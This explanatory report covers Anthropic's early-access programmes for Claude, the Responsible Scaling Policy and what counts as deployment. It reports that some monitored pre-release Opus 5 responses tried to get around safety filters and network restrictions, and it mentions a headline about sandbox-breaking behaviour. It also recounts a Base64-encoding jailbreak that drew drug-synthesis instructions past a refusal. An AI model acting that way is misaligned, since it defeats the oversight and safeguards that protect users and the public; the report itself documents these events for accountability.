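# Anthropic's early-access customers and its definitions of deployment, 2022 to 2026

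## What does early access to a Claude model mean?

Early access lets chosen outside customers use a new AI model before its maker launches it to the public. Anthropic, an American company, has offered early access to its Claude models since late 2022. Claude is a family of large language models, which are programs that learn from very large amounts of text to write, reason, code and operate other software. Most early-access customers are software companies that build products on Claude. They run the unreleased model on their own work, tell Anthropic where it fails, and try to have their products ready to use it on launch day.

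Anthropic also has a Responsible Scaling Policy (RSP), a voluntary policy that calls for stronger safeguards against catastrophic risks as its models become more capable. Much of the policy depends on when Anthropic "deploys" a model. An early-access model is available to some outside customers but not to the public, so it is not obvious whether Anthropic has deployed it.

### From training to launch

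Anthropic sells several lines of Claude models. Sonnet models are cheaper than the more capable Opus models, and Mythos models have ranked above both since April 2026. Fable is Anthropic's name for a Mythos model with extra safeguards against misuse in cybersecurity and biology.

A new model starts with pretraining. Claude Opus 5 learned at this stage from public web pages, public and private datasets, and data generated by other models, according to its *System Card* (2026), the document on abilities, tests and safeguards that Anthropic publishes with a model. Opus 5 then went through post-training, which turns a raw model into an assistant whose behaviour fits Claude's constitution, Anthropic's published account of the values it wants Claude to have. Opus 5's knowledge runs to May 2026 and Anthropic published the card on 24 July, which appears to leave at most twelve weeks for the last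 of the training, the testing and any customer trials.

During those weeks several versions of the model exist side by side. Engineers save snapshots, which are copies of the model at successive points in training. For Claude Opus 4, which Anthropic launched in May 2025, the *System Card* (2025) mentions several snapshots with broad safety training, several "helpful-only" snapshots without it, and a final release candidate. Some scored higher on tests related to weapons, others on hacking or on working without supervision. Anthropic therefore gave its decision-makers the scores of every snapshot, so that a low score from one could not hide a high score from another.

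Anthropic's own staff used its models before launch. The company monitored this use of Opus 5 and reported that in fewer than 0.01% of monitored responses the model tried to get around safety filters or network restrictions or, more rarely, to access a service illegitimately. *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026), Anthropic's announcement of its November 2026 models, says the prerelease versions helped its engineers through software migrations that would otherwise have been infeasible.

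Early access comes near the end of a model's development. Anthropic's *Behind the model launch* (2026), a post about Claude Opus 4.6, describes a small group of customers who receive "pre-production research models" days before everyone else and whose criticisms shape the released version. A customer's early copy may therefore be a different snapshot from the finished product.

At some point in the same period, Anthropic decides which safeguards the model needs. For Opus 4, Anthropic's Frontier Red Team tested for dangerous abilities and wrote a report, a separate Alignment Stress Testing team criticised it, and the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer (who is in charge of the RSP) made the decision. Anthropic described these steps in some detail, but its account of the release decision doesn't include customers' early access, either before or after the decision.

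Launch is the day Anthropic announces a model and opens it to the public or to all paying customers. Claude Sonnet 5 launched on 30 June 2026 and became available that day on every subscription plan, in the programming tool Claude Code, and through the API (the application programming interface, which lets other companies' software send requests to Claude), according to Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Sonnet 5* (2026). Cloud companies also resell Claude, and customers can get Fable 5.2 through Amazon Web Services, Google Cloud and Microsoft Azure, according to Business Today's *Anthropic launches Claude Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2*.

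### Who outside Anthropic may hold an unreleased or restricted model

Early-access customers get the model to find out whether it improves their products. The four companies in Anthropic's post on Opus 4.6 are typical. Harvey sells AI tools to lawyers, Shopify runs software for online shops, and bolt.new and Lovable let people build applications by describing them. In return, Anthropic gets bug reports and, on launch day, customers who can vouch for the model. Anthropic's description of the arrangement does not include looking for catastrophic risks. A lawyer checking the quality of the model's legal analysis may still find a safety problem by chance.

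External safety testers look for a model's dangerous abilities and its tendency to misbehave. Fable 5.2's outside evaluators before release included the UK's AI Security Institute, Frontier Design and METR, a research organisation that measures what AI systems can do on their own, as Hindustan Times' *Anthropic's new Claude Fable and Mythos models deliver momentum ahead of IPO* reports. The AI Security Institute tested Opus 5's hacking skills on a cyber range, a simulated network built for the purpose. METR's results for the September 2026 models agreed with Anthropic's view that the risk from automated AI research was low, according to Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1. Dianne Penn, who leads research product management at Anthropic, said that the US government also reviewed the 5.2 models and gave feedback before launch, as Hindustan Times' *Anthropic launches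 new AI models, Claude Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2* reports.

Cloud distribution partners get early access so they can sell the model. Amazon, Google and Microsoft offer Claude to their own business customers, and they need some preparation to open the service on launch day. Their engineers may therefore handle a model before the public can, though not to test it for their own products. This access matters more for security than for feedback, because it gives a thief one more place to look for the model's weights (the numbers produced by training, which are needed to run a copy).

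The remaining group is organisations in a restricted release, in which Anthropic announces a model but keeps it from the general public. Claude Mythos Preview was the first large case. Because the model was unusually good at finding and exploiting weaknesses in software, Anthropic gave it to certain government agencies, financial institutions and major software providers in April 2026, under a programme called Project Glasswing, so that they could repair their systems before attackers had a comparable tool. The public first got a model of that class on 9 June, when Anthropic released Fable (Nolan, 2026, *Anthropic releases its first Mythos-class model to the public*, Fortune).

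Restricted release has since become a standing arrangement. Organisations working in cybersecurity or biomedical research apply to a verification programme, and those that pass may use Mythos with fewer safeguards than Fable has. Anthropic outlined a similar arrangement in October 2024, in its online log of RSP changes. It would vet partners for trustworthiness and for the benefit of their intended use, to compensate for the looser filters. In its post on early access to Opus 4.6, Anthropic mentions no comparable vetting and presents the customers as businesses with demanding work to try.

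Early access by definition comes before a public launch, whereas a restricted release may never lead to a public launch of the same model. The groups also overlap. Government agencies were among the first to receive Mythos Preview, and the US government was among the reviewers of its successors. A company can be an early-access customer for one model and a verified user of another, so saying that a firm "had Claude early" doesn't make clear why it had access.

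### The Responsible Scaling Policy

Anthropic issued the first version of its Responsible Scaling Policy on 19 September 2023. The company wrote the policy itself, and no law required it to. The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer propose changes, and the board approves them in consultation with the Long-Term Benefit Trust, an oversight body within Anthropic's governance. Under *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), Anthropic also pays for an outside review about once a year, which checks whether the company followed the policy's main procedures but not whether its judgements were right.

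In its policy, Anthropic promises to apply stricter safeguards if a model reaches a certain level of dangerous ability, called a capability threshold. One threshold, as currently worded, is the ability to significantly help people with a basic technical background, such as an undergraduate science degree, to make or obtain and then use chemical or biological weapons that could cause catastrophic damage. Another is for AI research, and a model crosses it if it could replace all of Anthropic's research scientists and engineers at competitive cost, or if AI doubles the pace of progress in the field.

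The sets of safeguards are called AI Safety Levels (ASLs) and are numbered like the biosafety levels of laboratories. Anthropic released Claude Sonnet 3.7 and Claude Sonnet 4 under ASL-2, the ordinary set, which relies largely on the model's training to refuse harmful requests. ASL-3 adds safeguards that do not depend on the model refusing. Separate programs called classifiers check users' requests and Claude's answers, and block material that could help someone build a chemical or biological weapon. Under ASL-3, Anthropic also pays outsiders to look for ways around the blocks and protects the model's weights more closely against theft.

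In Anthropic's tests, Opus 4 responded harmlessly to 98.43% of tens of thousands of plainly harmful requests. With the ASL-3 safeguards switched on, the figure rose to 98.76%, and when Anthropic reran the biology questions, the safeguards stopped every harmful answer. The overall gain is small because ASL-3 targets the narrow group of requests where a single failure could matter most.

Opus 4 was the first model that Anthropic released under ASL-3. The company had not concluded that the model crossed the weapons threshold, but it could no longer rule this out, so it applied the stricter safeguards as a precaution. Similar uncertainty was one of its reasons for rewriting the policy in February 2026. Anthropic (2026) wrote that its models now pass most of the quick tests of biological knowledge, so it cannot argue that the risk is low, but the tests do not prove that the risk is high either.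 Its other two reasons were that governments had acted slowly and that one company alone might be unable to build the safeguards for still more capable models.

Until then Anthropic had promised neither to train nor to deploy a model capable of catastrophic harm without safeguards that kept the risk acceptable. Version 3.0 separated the steps that Anthropic plans to take whatever its competitors do from those it recommends for the whole industry and will not promise to take alone. It also introduced Risk Reports, public assessments every three to six months of the danger from Anthropic's models taken together. The ASL names survive as labels for safeguards already in use. The versions so far, with the dates and changes that Anthropic records in the policy's changelog, are these:

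| Version | In force from | Main changes |
|---|---|---|
| 1.0 | 19 September 2023 | First version |
| 2.0 | 15 October 2024 | Introduces capability thresholds with matching safeguards; "ASL" now refers only to safeguards, no longer to models as well |
| 2.1 | 31 March 2025 | Adds a weapons threshold concerning state programmes with moderate resources; splits the AI research threshold in two |
| 2.2 | 14 May 2025 | Excludes sophisticated insiders from the threats that ASL-3 security must withstand |
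| 3.0 | 24 February 2026 | Complete rewrite |
| 3.1 | 2 April 2026 | Clarifies the AI research threshold and Anthropic's freedom to pause whenever it sees fit |
| 3.2 | 29 April 2026 | Lets the Long-Term Benefit Trust request outside review of Risk Reports |
| 3.3 | 26 May 2026 | Revises the threshold for novel chemical and biological weapons |
| 3.4 | 8 July 2026 | Revises the AI research threshold; sets a cut-off date for what each Risk Report covers |

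Opus 4 therefore came out under version 2.2, and Mythos Preview under the rewritten policy.

### When do the policy's duties begin?

If deployment means any use by outsiders, the policy would require Anthropic to finish its threshold tests and have the right safeguards running before Harvey or Shopify sent a request. If it means public launch, those duties begin later, and customers can use a model whose risks Anthropic is still assessing. The gap between early access and launch may be only days long, but Anthropic knows least about the finished model during that time.

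Whether deployment should be counted from first outside use or from launch depends partly on the danger in question. When Anthropic issued version 2.2 of its policy, it explained that its main worry about weapons involves large numbers of people with access to a model without safeguards. A few known companies under contract add little to that risk, which favours counting from launch. First outside use seems the more natural starting point for theft of the weights, or for a model that acts against its users' wishes inside a customer's systems, because neither requires many users. The answer one can draw from the policy has also changed as its wording has changed from version to version.

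### What the evidence consists of

Most of the record comes from Anthropic's own publications, which describe tests in detail but give little information about customers. The system cards for Opus 4 and Opus 5 report results from the final model unless they specify otherwise, so the figures may not describe the snapshot that early customers had. The post on Opus 4.6 says access began "days" before launch but gives no starting date. Anthropic does publish some of its lapses. In October 2024 it listed four ways it had fallen short of the first RSP, including a round of tests that it finished three days late. None of the four concerned customer access, which may mean that there was no breach, or that nobody at Anthropic thought the policy covered early access.

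Customers' statements show that a company had access to a model and what the company tried with it. Many of these statements reach the public through Anthropic's launch posts, where the customers have products to promote and Anthropic chooses the quotations. In the post on Opus 4.6, Anthropic wrote that not all the feedback was glowing but described no complaints about the model.

Press reports are more independent and often less detailed. Palazzolo's *Anthropic Readies Model That Reads Users' Intentions Better*, published by The Information in October 2026, reported that a new Claude model was on its way. EconoTimes' *User Says Unreleased Anthropic Model May Infer Intent From Brief Requests* (2026) attributes the description of the model to a person who had used it, and notes that no benchmark results were public. Such reports are fair evidence that someone willing to talk to a journalist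 had access, but poor evidence of when the access began or on what terms.

The contracts would settle many of these points, but most are unpublished. Under version 3.4 of the Responsible Scaling Policy, the Responsible Scaling Officer reviews major contracts, such as deployment partnerships, for consistency with the policy. Outsiders cannot repeat this review, because Anthropic reserves the right to remove from its public Risk Reports details of the organisations it works with and anything its contracts require it to keep confidential.

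## Who used Claude before its public release in March 2023?

Anthropic announced Claude on 14 March 2023. By then, invited individuals had been talking to it through Slack, a handful of software companies had built it into their products, and anyone with an iPhone had been able to use it for about five weeks. Anthropic's staff had access to a working version from 2022, but the company decided not to release it.

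### The decision to hold Claude back in 2022

In its strategy statement *Core views on AI safety*, published on 8 March 2023, Anthropic explained that it had trained the first version of Claude in the spring of 2022 and had chosen to use it for safety research "rather than public deployments". It had since begun deploying Claude because the gap between Claude and the best publicly available systems had narrowed. In the same passage, Anthropic explained that it publishes little of its work on making models more capable because it does not want to speed up the field. On that reasoning, a chatbot far ahead of anything the public had seen would put more pressure on other companies to hurry than one only slightly ahead.

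In 2024 Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, gave TIME a more personal account of the decision not to release Claude. Perrigo's *Inside Anthropic* reports that in the summer of 2022, when the company had about 50 employees and had just finished training Claude, Amodei kept the model inside the company for more safety testing because he was worried about the consequences of releasing it. About three months later OpenAI launched ChatGPT. Amodei compared his position to the prisoner's dilemma, a game theory problem in which each side gains by acting selfishly but both end up worse off if both do so. He told TIME he suspected he had made the right choice, though it was "not totally clear-cut".

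Amodei returned to the subject in February 2026 on a podcast hosted by the investor Nikhil Kamath. NDTV quotes him as saying that a release might "kick off an arms race" and leave too little time to build such systems safely. Tech Newsday's *Amodei says Anthropic had Claude before ChatGPT* (2026) reports that he called the decision to delay release "very commercially expensive".

The spring and summer dates are compatible if Anthropic trained the underlying model in the spring and finished turning it into an assistant some months later, but that is a guess. The accounts of motive are a bigger problem because they all come from Anthropic and date from after ChatGPT's success. By then, having held back was good for the reputation of a company that presents itself as cautious. The accounts are decent evidence that Anthropic decided to hold back, but weaker evidence of its main reasons at the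 time.

Some readers doubted that Anthropic had held back for long enough. On a forum thread about the strategy statement, *Anthropic's Core Views on AI Safety*, one commenter recalled an Anthropic employee saying that the company wanted to stay near the front in AI capabilities, but not at it. The commenter objected that Claude seemed to have come out while it was still better than anything the public could use, but suggested that unreleased models elsewhere may have been as good. This has some support, since Notion, which makes software for notes and documents, later wrote that it had early access to OpenAI's GPT-4 in the autumn of 2022. OpenAI then presented GPT-4 at the same time as Anthropic presented Claude, as The Decoder's *Anthropic introduces Claude, an AI assistant trained by an AI* noted. The objection is therefore weak for launch day but stronger for the preceding months, when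 the public's point of comparison was ChatGPT. Even then Claude's lead was uneven. A comparison by the data company Scale AI, which The Decoder quoted, found Claude more fun and more inclined to refuse inappropriate requests, but worse at writing code and about equal at calculation and logic.

### When outside testing began

Neither Anthropic nor the press gave a starting date for this early access. Anthropic wrote in its launch announcement, *Introducing Claude* (2023), that it had worked "for the past few months" with partners in a "closed alpha". TechCrunch reported the same day, in text carried by Slashdot's *Anthropic Launches Claude, a Chatbot To Rival OpenAI's ChatGPT*, that Anthropic had quietly tested Claude with its launch partners after "a closed beta late last year".

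An alpha is usually an early, rough version of software for a few testers, and a beta is a later, more finished version for a larger group. If TechCrunch and Anthropic both used the terms this way, their accounts conflict, because TechCrunch reported that the beta ended before the partner testing that Anthropic called an alpha.

Claude probably had two groups of testers before its public release. In January 2023, TechCrunch's *Anthropic's Claude improves on ChatGPT but still suffers from limitations* described a closed beta whose members used Claude through Slack. TechCrunch had not managed to get access itself, but it quoted three individual members: Riley Goodside of Scale AI, Stanford doctoral student Yann Dubois, and AI researcher Dan Elton. They had posted their conversations with Claude on Twitter over a weekend, after an embargo on media coverage ended. Slashdot reposted the article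 on 11 January, so the embargo probably ended on the weekend of 7 and 8 January. Notion and Quora needed to connect their own software to the model, and Anthropic called this work with companies an alpha.

The explanation fits the dates, but Anthropic may have used "alpha" for everything before launch. Other outlets were no more consistent. *There's a new ChatGPT rival in town and its name is Claude* (Gain, 2023) repeated "closed alpha", while The Decoder reported after the launch that Claude was still "only available in a closed beta version". Under either label, Anthropic decided who got in. Outside use had begun by late 2022, according to TechCrunch, and it grew in stages. Amodei told Bloomberg that the company had been slowly rolling out tests (Metz, 2023, *New ChatGPT Challenger Emerges With 'Claude'*).

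### What the six partners built

Anthropic named Notion, Quora and DuckDuckGo as partners in the closed alpha. Its launch announcement also quotes executives of Juni Learning, Robin AI and AssemblyAI. TechCrunch listed all of these companies except Juni Learning as testers before launch, although Juni's chief executive spoke of having already chosen Claude.

Quora, the question-and-answer site, put Claude into Poe, an app in which users choose among several chatbots. Its chief executive, Adam D'Angelo, announced an invitation-only test of Poe on Apple's iOS on 21 December 2022, in a post quoted by Gruber (2022). He wanted to fix scaling problems and get feedback before opening the app to everyone. Claude may not have been in Poe yet. Slashdot's *Quora Launches Poe, a Way To Talk To AI Chatbots Like ChatGPT*, published that week, lists "several" models, including ChatGPT, but does not name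 Anthropic. By 8 February 2023, Nieman Lab's *Is the future about one all-knowing AI or many?* (2023) was recommending Poe to any reader with an iPhone or a Mac, and Claude was one of its three bots. The app had called it "Heron" until a few days earlier, so some of Poe's testers may have used Claude without knowing it.

That April, Semafor's *Quora CEO Adam D'Angelo on Poe becoming the web browser for AI* reported that the other two bots in Poe ran on OpenAI's technology and that D'Angelo sat on OpenAI's board. A director of Anthropic's closest competitor therefore ran one of Anthropic's first test customers. If Anthropic had hoped that holding Claude back would keep its abilities from alarming competitors, it can't have expected this to work while Quora was testing Claude.

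Notion's product was Notion AI, which drafts and summarises text inside a user's documents. It began as an invitation-only alpha, which Dataconomy dated to 16 November 2022, two weeks before ChatGPT came out. Notion opened it to everyone on 22 February 2023, with 20 free responses per member and a price of $10 per member per month after that (Notion, 2023). Nearly two million people had joined the alpha's waiting list, according to Notion, while Engadget's *Notion's AI editor is now available to anyone who wants writing help* gives the number as more than two million.

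The evidence does not show that outsiders began using Claude in November. Notion already had GPT-4 that autumn. Its chief executive, Ivan Zhao, told Tech Brew in March 2023 that the company worked with several model providers, including OpenAI and Anthropic, and compared this to renting servers from Amazon (*Inside Notion's strategic bet on generative AI*, 2023). In Anthropic's announcement, Notion's chief operating officer, Akshay Kothari, said only that Claude's writing and summarising "contribute to" the assistant's development. It is unclear whether any of the two million people on the list used Claude during the alpha.

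The search company DuckDuckGo launched DuckAssist on 8 March 2023, according to SiliconANGLE's *DuckDuckGo launches generative AI search assistant* (2023). DuckAssist placed a short written answer above the ordinary search results when Wikipedia seemed likely to contain one. DuckDuckGo's own software found the relevant passages, and a language model turned them into a reply. In TechCrunch's *DuckDuckGo dabbles with AI search*, the founder, Gabe Weinberg, identified the models as OpenAI's Davinci and Anthropic's Claude. He said that more than 99% of the source material was Wikipedia, to reduce invented answers, and that the company marked every answer as unchecked.

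Of all the products, DuckAssist gave Claude the fewest ways to make mistakes, and Anthropic probably learned the least from it. DuckDuckGo promised users that it would pass on their questions without identifying details and that neither supplier would train on them. Comments sent through the feedback link under each answer went only to DuckDuckGo, so Anthropic would have heard about mistakes only if DuckDuckGo passed them on. However, Steve Fischer, DuckDuckGo's chief business officer, said that Anthropic was working closely with the company to improve DuckAssist's answers.

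Juni Learning, an online education company, used Claude to run a tutoring bot on Discord. Its chief executive, Vivian Shen, said that Juni had compared Claude with competing models and found the others' answers superficial. In the week of Claude's public release, Search Engine Journal described the bot as available around the clock for mathematics, science, writing and foreign languages. It also prepared students for the SAT, ACT and PSAT, American tests taken in the last years of school, so many of its users were probably teenagers. The bot's starting date is not on record.

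Robin AI used Claude to review contracts and propose wording more favourable to its customers. Its chief executive, Richard Robinson, said that since the company had deployed Claude in its product, users had been more engaged and Robin AI had closed more deals. Those effects take time to notice, so paying customers had probably been using Claude for at least some weeks before Anthropic announced it. However, Robinson gave no date, and suppliers have a commercial interest in publishing such praise.

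AssemblyAI sells software that transcribes and analyses speech. The evidence that it used Claude is weak. Its founder, Dylan Fox, spoke of shipping features faster with Anthropic's help and of looking forward to the partnership, but he did not name a product. The company may have been testing Claude without yet offering it to anyone.

### How many people could reach Claude before launch

Three of the products were open to the public before 14 March. The dates come from Notion's release note, from SiliconANGLE for DuckAssist, and from Nieman Lab for Poe.

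| Product | Open to the public | Days before launch | Who could use it | Other models behind it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Poe | By 8 February 2023 | At least 34 | Anyone with an iPhone, iPad or recent Mac | Yes, as separate bots |
| Notion AI | 22 February 2023 | 20 | Any Notion user | Yes, in unknown proportion |
| DuckAssist | 8 March 2023 | 6 | Users of DuckDuckGo's apps and browser extensions, in English | Yes, in unknown proportion |

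None of the companies said how many people used Claude, and their total audiences give only a very loose upper limit. Notion had more than 20 million users in March 2023, according to Tech Brew, and DuckDuckGo had put its own at 80 million in November 2020, according to SiliconANGLE. Many of these people would never have turned on the AI features, and OpenAI's models wrote some of the answers in Notion AI and DuckAssist. Poe's audience is unknown, but every message to its bot named Claude went to Claude. Millions of people could have had access to Claude before launch, but the number who used it could be far smaller.

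"Closed" therefore described access for companies building on Claude, not for people talking to it. Nieman Lab wrote on 8 February, more than a month before the announcement, that Claude had not been "available publicly until now". Metz tried it through Poe for her launch-day article, without needing Anthropic to give her access.

A partner's product can be a more controlled setting than a public release, since the partner can restrict the questions and Anthropic can cut the partner off. This describes DuckAssist well, but it fits Poe badly because Poe offered open-ended conversation on any subject, as Anthropic's own chat interface did.

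In its strategy statement of 8 March 2023, six days before it announced Claude, Anthropic wrote that it had already "begun deploying Claude". It had used the phrase "public deployments" for what it avoided in 2022, so it may have considered its work with partners a less public kind of deployment. But by 8 March, two of the partners' products had been open to everyone for weeks.

### What Anthropic reported from the test

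Anthropic wrote in its announcement that the alpha had let it "carefully test out our systems in the wild" and that it was ready to offer Claude more widely. Its one general finding was that early customers reported Claude was much less likely to produce harmful outputs, easier to talk to and easier to steer. Anthropic did not publish the number of conversations, the rate of harmful answers, the model used for comparison, or any problems found in testing. The quoted customers discuss the quality of Claude's writing, which they are well placed to judge.

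Early access may have helped Anthropic test the infrastructure for serving its models, because an app like Poe puts it under real load, which is hard to imitate internally. A spokesperson told TechCrunch that Anthropic had spent several months investing in that infrastructure and was confident of meeting demand. D'Angelo had given scalability as a reason for keeping Poe invitation-only at first.

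Invited individuals and journalists reported the failures that are on record. Elton found that Claude refused to give instructions for making methamphetamine when asked in ordinary English, but gave them when he wrote the request in Base64, a way of encoding data as plain characters. He also got it to invent a name for a chemical that doesn't exist and to give dubious instructions for producing weapons-grade uranium. Dubois found it worse than ChatGPT at mathematics. TechCrunch reported all of this in January, before Poe was open to the public, and Anthropic said then that it planned to refine Claude. There is no record of whether it closed the Base64 loophole before ordinary iPhone users got access.

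Two journalists tried Claude through Poe and found milder problems. Joshua Benton of Nieman Lab asked all three bots which American local news organisations were doing well with digital subscriptions. He judged Claude's answer by far the best, but it put The Boston Globe's digital subscribers at over 70,000 when the true figure was well over 200,000. Metz asked for nicknames for a daughter and a son and got "princess" and "champ". Claude acknowledged the stereotype when she questioned it. Julie Carpenter, a researcher at California Polytechnic State University, told her that many people would take the first answer and move on. Amodei told Metz that all these models, including Anthropic's, "sometimes hallucinate".

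Anthropic also wrote that it had chosen the companies and products "with care". It hinted at only one criterion, a wish to support businesses and nonprofits that inform people and make them more productive, though all six partners it named were businesses. If Anthropic meant that it avoided products in which people could misuse Claude, contract review and Wikipedia summaries were sensible choices, a tutoring bot for students called for close supervision, and Poe is difficult to explain. If it meant that it picked reputable companies with many users and a clear purpose for the model, Quora and Notion were obvious candidates. The announcement supports the second interpretation a little better, since it presents the partners as examples of what customers could build.

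### What changed on 14 March 2023

The launch mainly changed who could build with Claude. Anthropic offered two models, Claude and the faster and cheaper Claude Instant, through a chat interface and an API. Companies still had to join a waiting list, and Anthropic aimed to let them in within days, according to Metz. TechCrunch reported that the company had not yet given prices, but Search Engine Journal soon published them, along with an invitation to sign up for "early access". The Decoder's description of the product as still in closed beta was therefore reasonable. 14 March counts as the launch because Anthropic announced the model that day and any company could apply.

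People who wanted to chat with Claude still went to Poe. VentureBeat's *How to chat with OpenAI GPT-4 and Anthropic Claude now* called it the only consumer internet product offering the model in the week of the launch. Quora kept the existing Claude bot free and unlimited, and on launch day it added a stronger version, Claude+. Users got one free Claude+ message a day, and subscribers paying $9.99 a month got more. Search Engine Journal reported that Poe used Claude-v1.2, while the model Anthropic sold was Claude-v1. Anthropic did not publish which snapshot each partner had received in the preceding months, or how much any of them differed from the model it had held back in 2022.

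Anthropic also had no scaling policy when it released Claude in March 2023. In its strategy statement of 8 March, it wrote that it planned "in the near future" to make public commitments to develop models beyond a certain level of capability only if they could meet safety standards, and to let an independent organisation evaluate its models. The first Responsible Scaling Policy followed on 19 September 2023. When Quora offered Claude to the public, Anthropic had not yet published any threshold that Claude had to stay below, or a definition of deployment that would have settled whether giving Quora's users access counted.

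## Which companies get new Claude models early, and how early?

Since 2025, most of the customers named as early testers of Claude have been software companies, and makers of coding tools appear most often. Anthropic wrote in February 2026 that these customers get a new model "days" before the public does. At least one customer seems to have had early access to Claude Opus 5 for at least six days in July 2026, and a leak from the coding tool Cursor points to at least sixteen days for a model that Anthropic had not announced. Anthropic's description of the programme does not explain how it picks companies, but its dispute with Windsurf, another coding tool, showed one reason for leaving a company out.

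### How coding tools became the core group

Anthropic launched Claude 2 in July 2023 and Claude 3 in March 2024, but neither became the default model in Cursor, an AI code editor. In Anthropic's *A conversation with Cursor on building coding agents for professional developers*, Cursor's co-founder Michael Truell recalls that his team began work at the end of 2022 and at first relied on other companies' models. After Claude 3.5 Sonnet came out in June 2024, a few of his colleagues compared the models on the market by scoring them on fixed tasks, using them for their own work and running A/B tests, which compare results from separate groups of users given different models. Claude's lead surprised them, and Cursor switched to it quickly.

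Truell describes Cursor choosing among models already on sale, so it seems to have become an important Claude customer before it became an early tester. Tom Brown, a co-founder of Anthropic, also dates the relationship to Claude 3.5, calling Cursor a trusted partner since that model, according to Digital Trends' *Stung by OpenAI pulling GPT models from Cursor?*

Cognition started using Claude at about the same time. Its product, Devin, is an AI agent that takes on whole programming jobs, such as moving a company's code from one system to another. Silas Alberti, who leads research at Cognition, told Anthropic that his team had run nearly every generation of Claude inside Devin. In Anthropic's *Working at the frontier* (2026), he dates the first big improvement to late 2024, when Claude 3.6 Sonnet could use one tool after another without losing track of the task. Cognition's own use of Devin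 tripled after the team switched to that model.

Cursor, Devin and Microsoft's GitHub Copilot could all offer Claude Opus 4 and Sonnet 4 directly on launch day, 22 May 2025, according to Techzine's *Windsurf, acquired by OpenAI, gets the cold shoulder from Anthropic* (2025). A company that sells a model on the day it comes out has normally connected its software to that model beforehand, so launch-day availability is fair evidence of some early access, though it doesn't show how much.

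Code is quick to test because a program either runs or fails, while Harvey had to bring in experienced lawyers to judge Opus 4.6's legal work. Coding companies also employ the kind of people who use their products, so their staff can try a new model in their daily work. Alberti's most demanding engineers do this with each new model and ask whether they would keep the code it writes.

Several of these companies have also built tests that Anthropic can use. Cursor developed CursorBench after noticing that public benchmark scores no longer matched developers' reactions. One task gives the model an error report and the word "fix", and another tests whether the model objects when the user blames the wrong part of the program. The Cursor instalment of Anthropic's *Working at the frontier* describes the company as an unusually neutral judge because it sells every major developer's models alongside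 its own. That is a fair point about comparisons between models, but Cursor also profits from developers' excitement about new ones.

Coding companies are also heavy users. A chatbot may call the model once to answer a question, but a coding agent calls it repeatedly as it reads files, changes them and runs tests. Truell considers the shift from answering questions to carrying out whole tasks the most important improvement in the models. Cursor grew from 15 employees to 700 in two years and claims users at more than 60% of the Fortune 500. Such companies pay part of their revenue to the suppliers of their models, so Anthropic has a commercial reason to have these customers ready on launch day.

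### What customers and Anthropic have disclosed

Anthropic does not always name its testers. When it launched Claude Opus 4.5 in November 2025, it relayed feedback from "early testers" that the model could finish tasks that had been impossible for Sonnet 4.5, but MacRumors' *Anthropic Launches Claude Opus 4.5 With Improved Coding and Agent Capabilities* (2025) does not name them. BeInCrypto's *Claude Opus 4.8 Rolls Out* (2026) likewise reports praise for the model's reliability and judgement from unnamed early testers.

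Anthropic's post about Opus 4.6, published between those two launches, is much more informative. Two of the four companies in it, bolt.new and Lovable, make coding tools. Shopify's engineers also tested the model mainly on programming. One of them, Ben Lafferty, said this was among the first early-access periods in which he had no substantial feedback to give, so Shopify must have been through several early-access periods before February 2026.

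Anthropic named the payments company Stripe as an early tester of Claude Fable 5, which launched on 9 June 2026. During early testing, Stripe used the model to update code throughout a 50-million-line codebase in a day, and estimated that the work would have taken a team more than two months. IMC, a trading firm, ran the model through its own evaluations. GitHub's chief product officer, Mario Rodriguez, also mentioned "our early testing" in a statement quoted in Enterprise AI World's *Anthropic Releases Claude Fable 5*.

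Anthropic's launch post *Introducing Claude Opus 5* gives the most detail on early-access customers, with 24 statements from them. About half the statements are about writing, reviewing or repairing software, including ones about Cursor, Devin, Lovable, JetBrains' code editors and Amazon's coding tool Kiro. The rest cover finance, law, genomics, business documents and slide presentations. Coding companies were still the largest group, but by then Anthropic was also collecting opinions from many other industries.

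A score on a customer's benchmark doesn't prove that the customer had early access, because Anthropic may have run the test itself. Anthropic reported Fable 5's scores on Cognition's FrontierCode and on a finance benchmark by Hebbia, which makes AI software for financial analysis, but did not specify in that passage whether those companies ran the tests. In a footnote to its announcement of Opus 5.5, which launched in September 2026, Anthropic attributed the scores on AutomationBench, a test of business tasks, to an evaluation that Zapier ran "during early access". Zapier, which sells software for automating office work, also appears among the testers of Opus 5.

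The named customers for the latest models, Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2, are Shopify and Mozilla. TechRadar's *‘It feels like working with another staff-level engineer’* quotes Shopify's Tom Pritchard, who said that after a few exchanges he could "almost always" hand over a task to Fable 5.2 and trust it to finish. He probably had access before the announcement, since he could hardly have formed that opinion in the hours after it.

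Mozilla, which makes the Firefox browser, used Mythos 5.2 to look for security flaws. Its engineer Brian Grinstead said the model roughly doubled what Mythos 5.1 had found in an earlier campaign, according to Help Net Security's *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (2026). He added that Mozilla had worked with Anthropic "all year" on successive models. Mythos 5.1 was limited to vetted partners, according to Axios' *Anthropic releases new models, cost structures and safeguards* (2026), so Mozilla appears to have been a restricted-release customer for that model and an early tester of Mythos 5.2.

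"Early testing" can also refer to testing in Anthropic's own products, so the phrase alone doesn't show that outside customers had the model. For example, Help Net Security reports that in early testing across the Claude app, Claude Code and Cowork, Anthropic recorded about 55% fewer blocked requests with Fable 5.2 than with Fable 5.1.

| Model | Launch | Customers named | How long they had it | Who says so |
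|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4 and Sonnet 4 | 22 May 2025 | Cursor, Cognition and GitHub, which offered them on launch day | | Techzine |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 24 November 2025 | | | MacRumors |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | February 2026 | Harvey, bolt.new, Shopify, Lovable | "Days" | Anthropic |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 28 May 2026 | | | BeInCrypto |
| Claude Fable 5 | 9 June 2026 | Stripe, IMC, GitHub | | Anthropic; Enterprise AI World |
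| Claude Opus 5 | 24 July 2026 | Cursor, Cognition, Lovable, JetBrains, Amazon (Kiro), Zapier, Box and others | Probably six days or more, for one customer | Anthropic |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 22 September 2026 | Zapier | | Anthropic |
| Claude Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2 | 9 November 2026 | Shopify (Fable), Mozilla (Mythos) | | TechRadar; Help Net Security |

An empty cell means the source in the last column gives no name or length. The table leaves out all launches before Claude 4 and several later ones, including Sonnet 4.6, Opus 4.7, Sonnet 5, Fable 5.1 and Sonnet 5.5, so a company missing from it may still have had early access.

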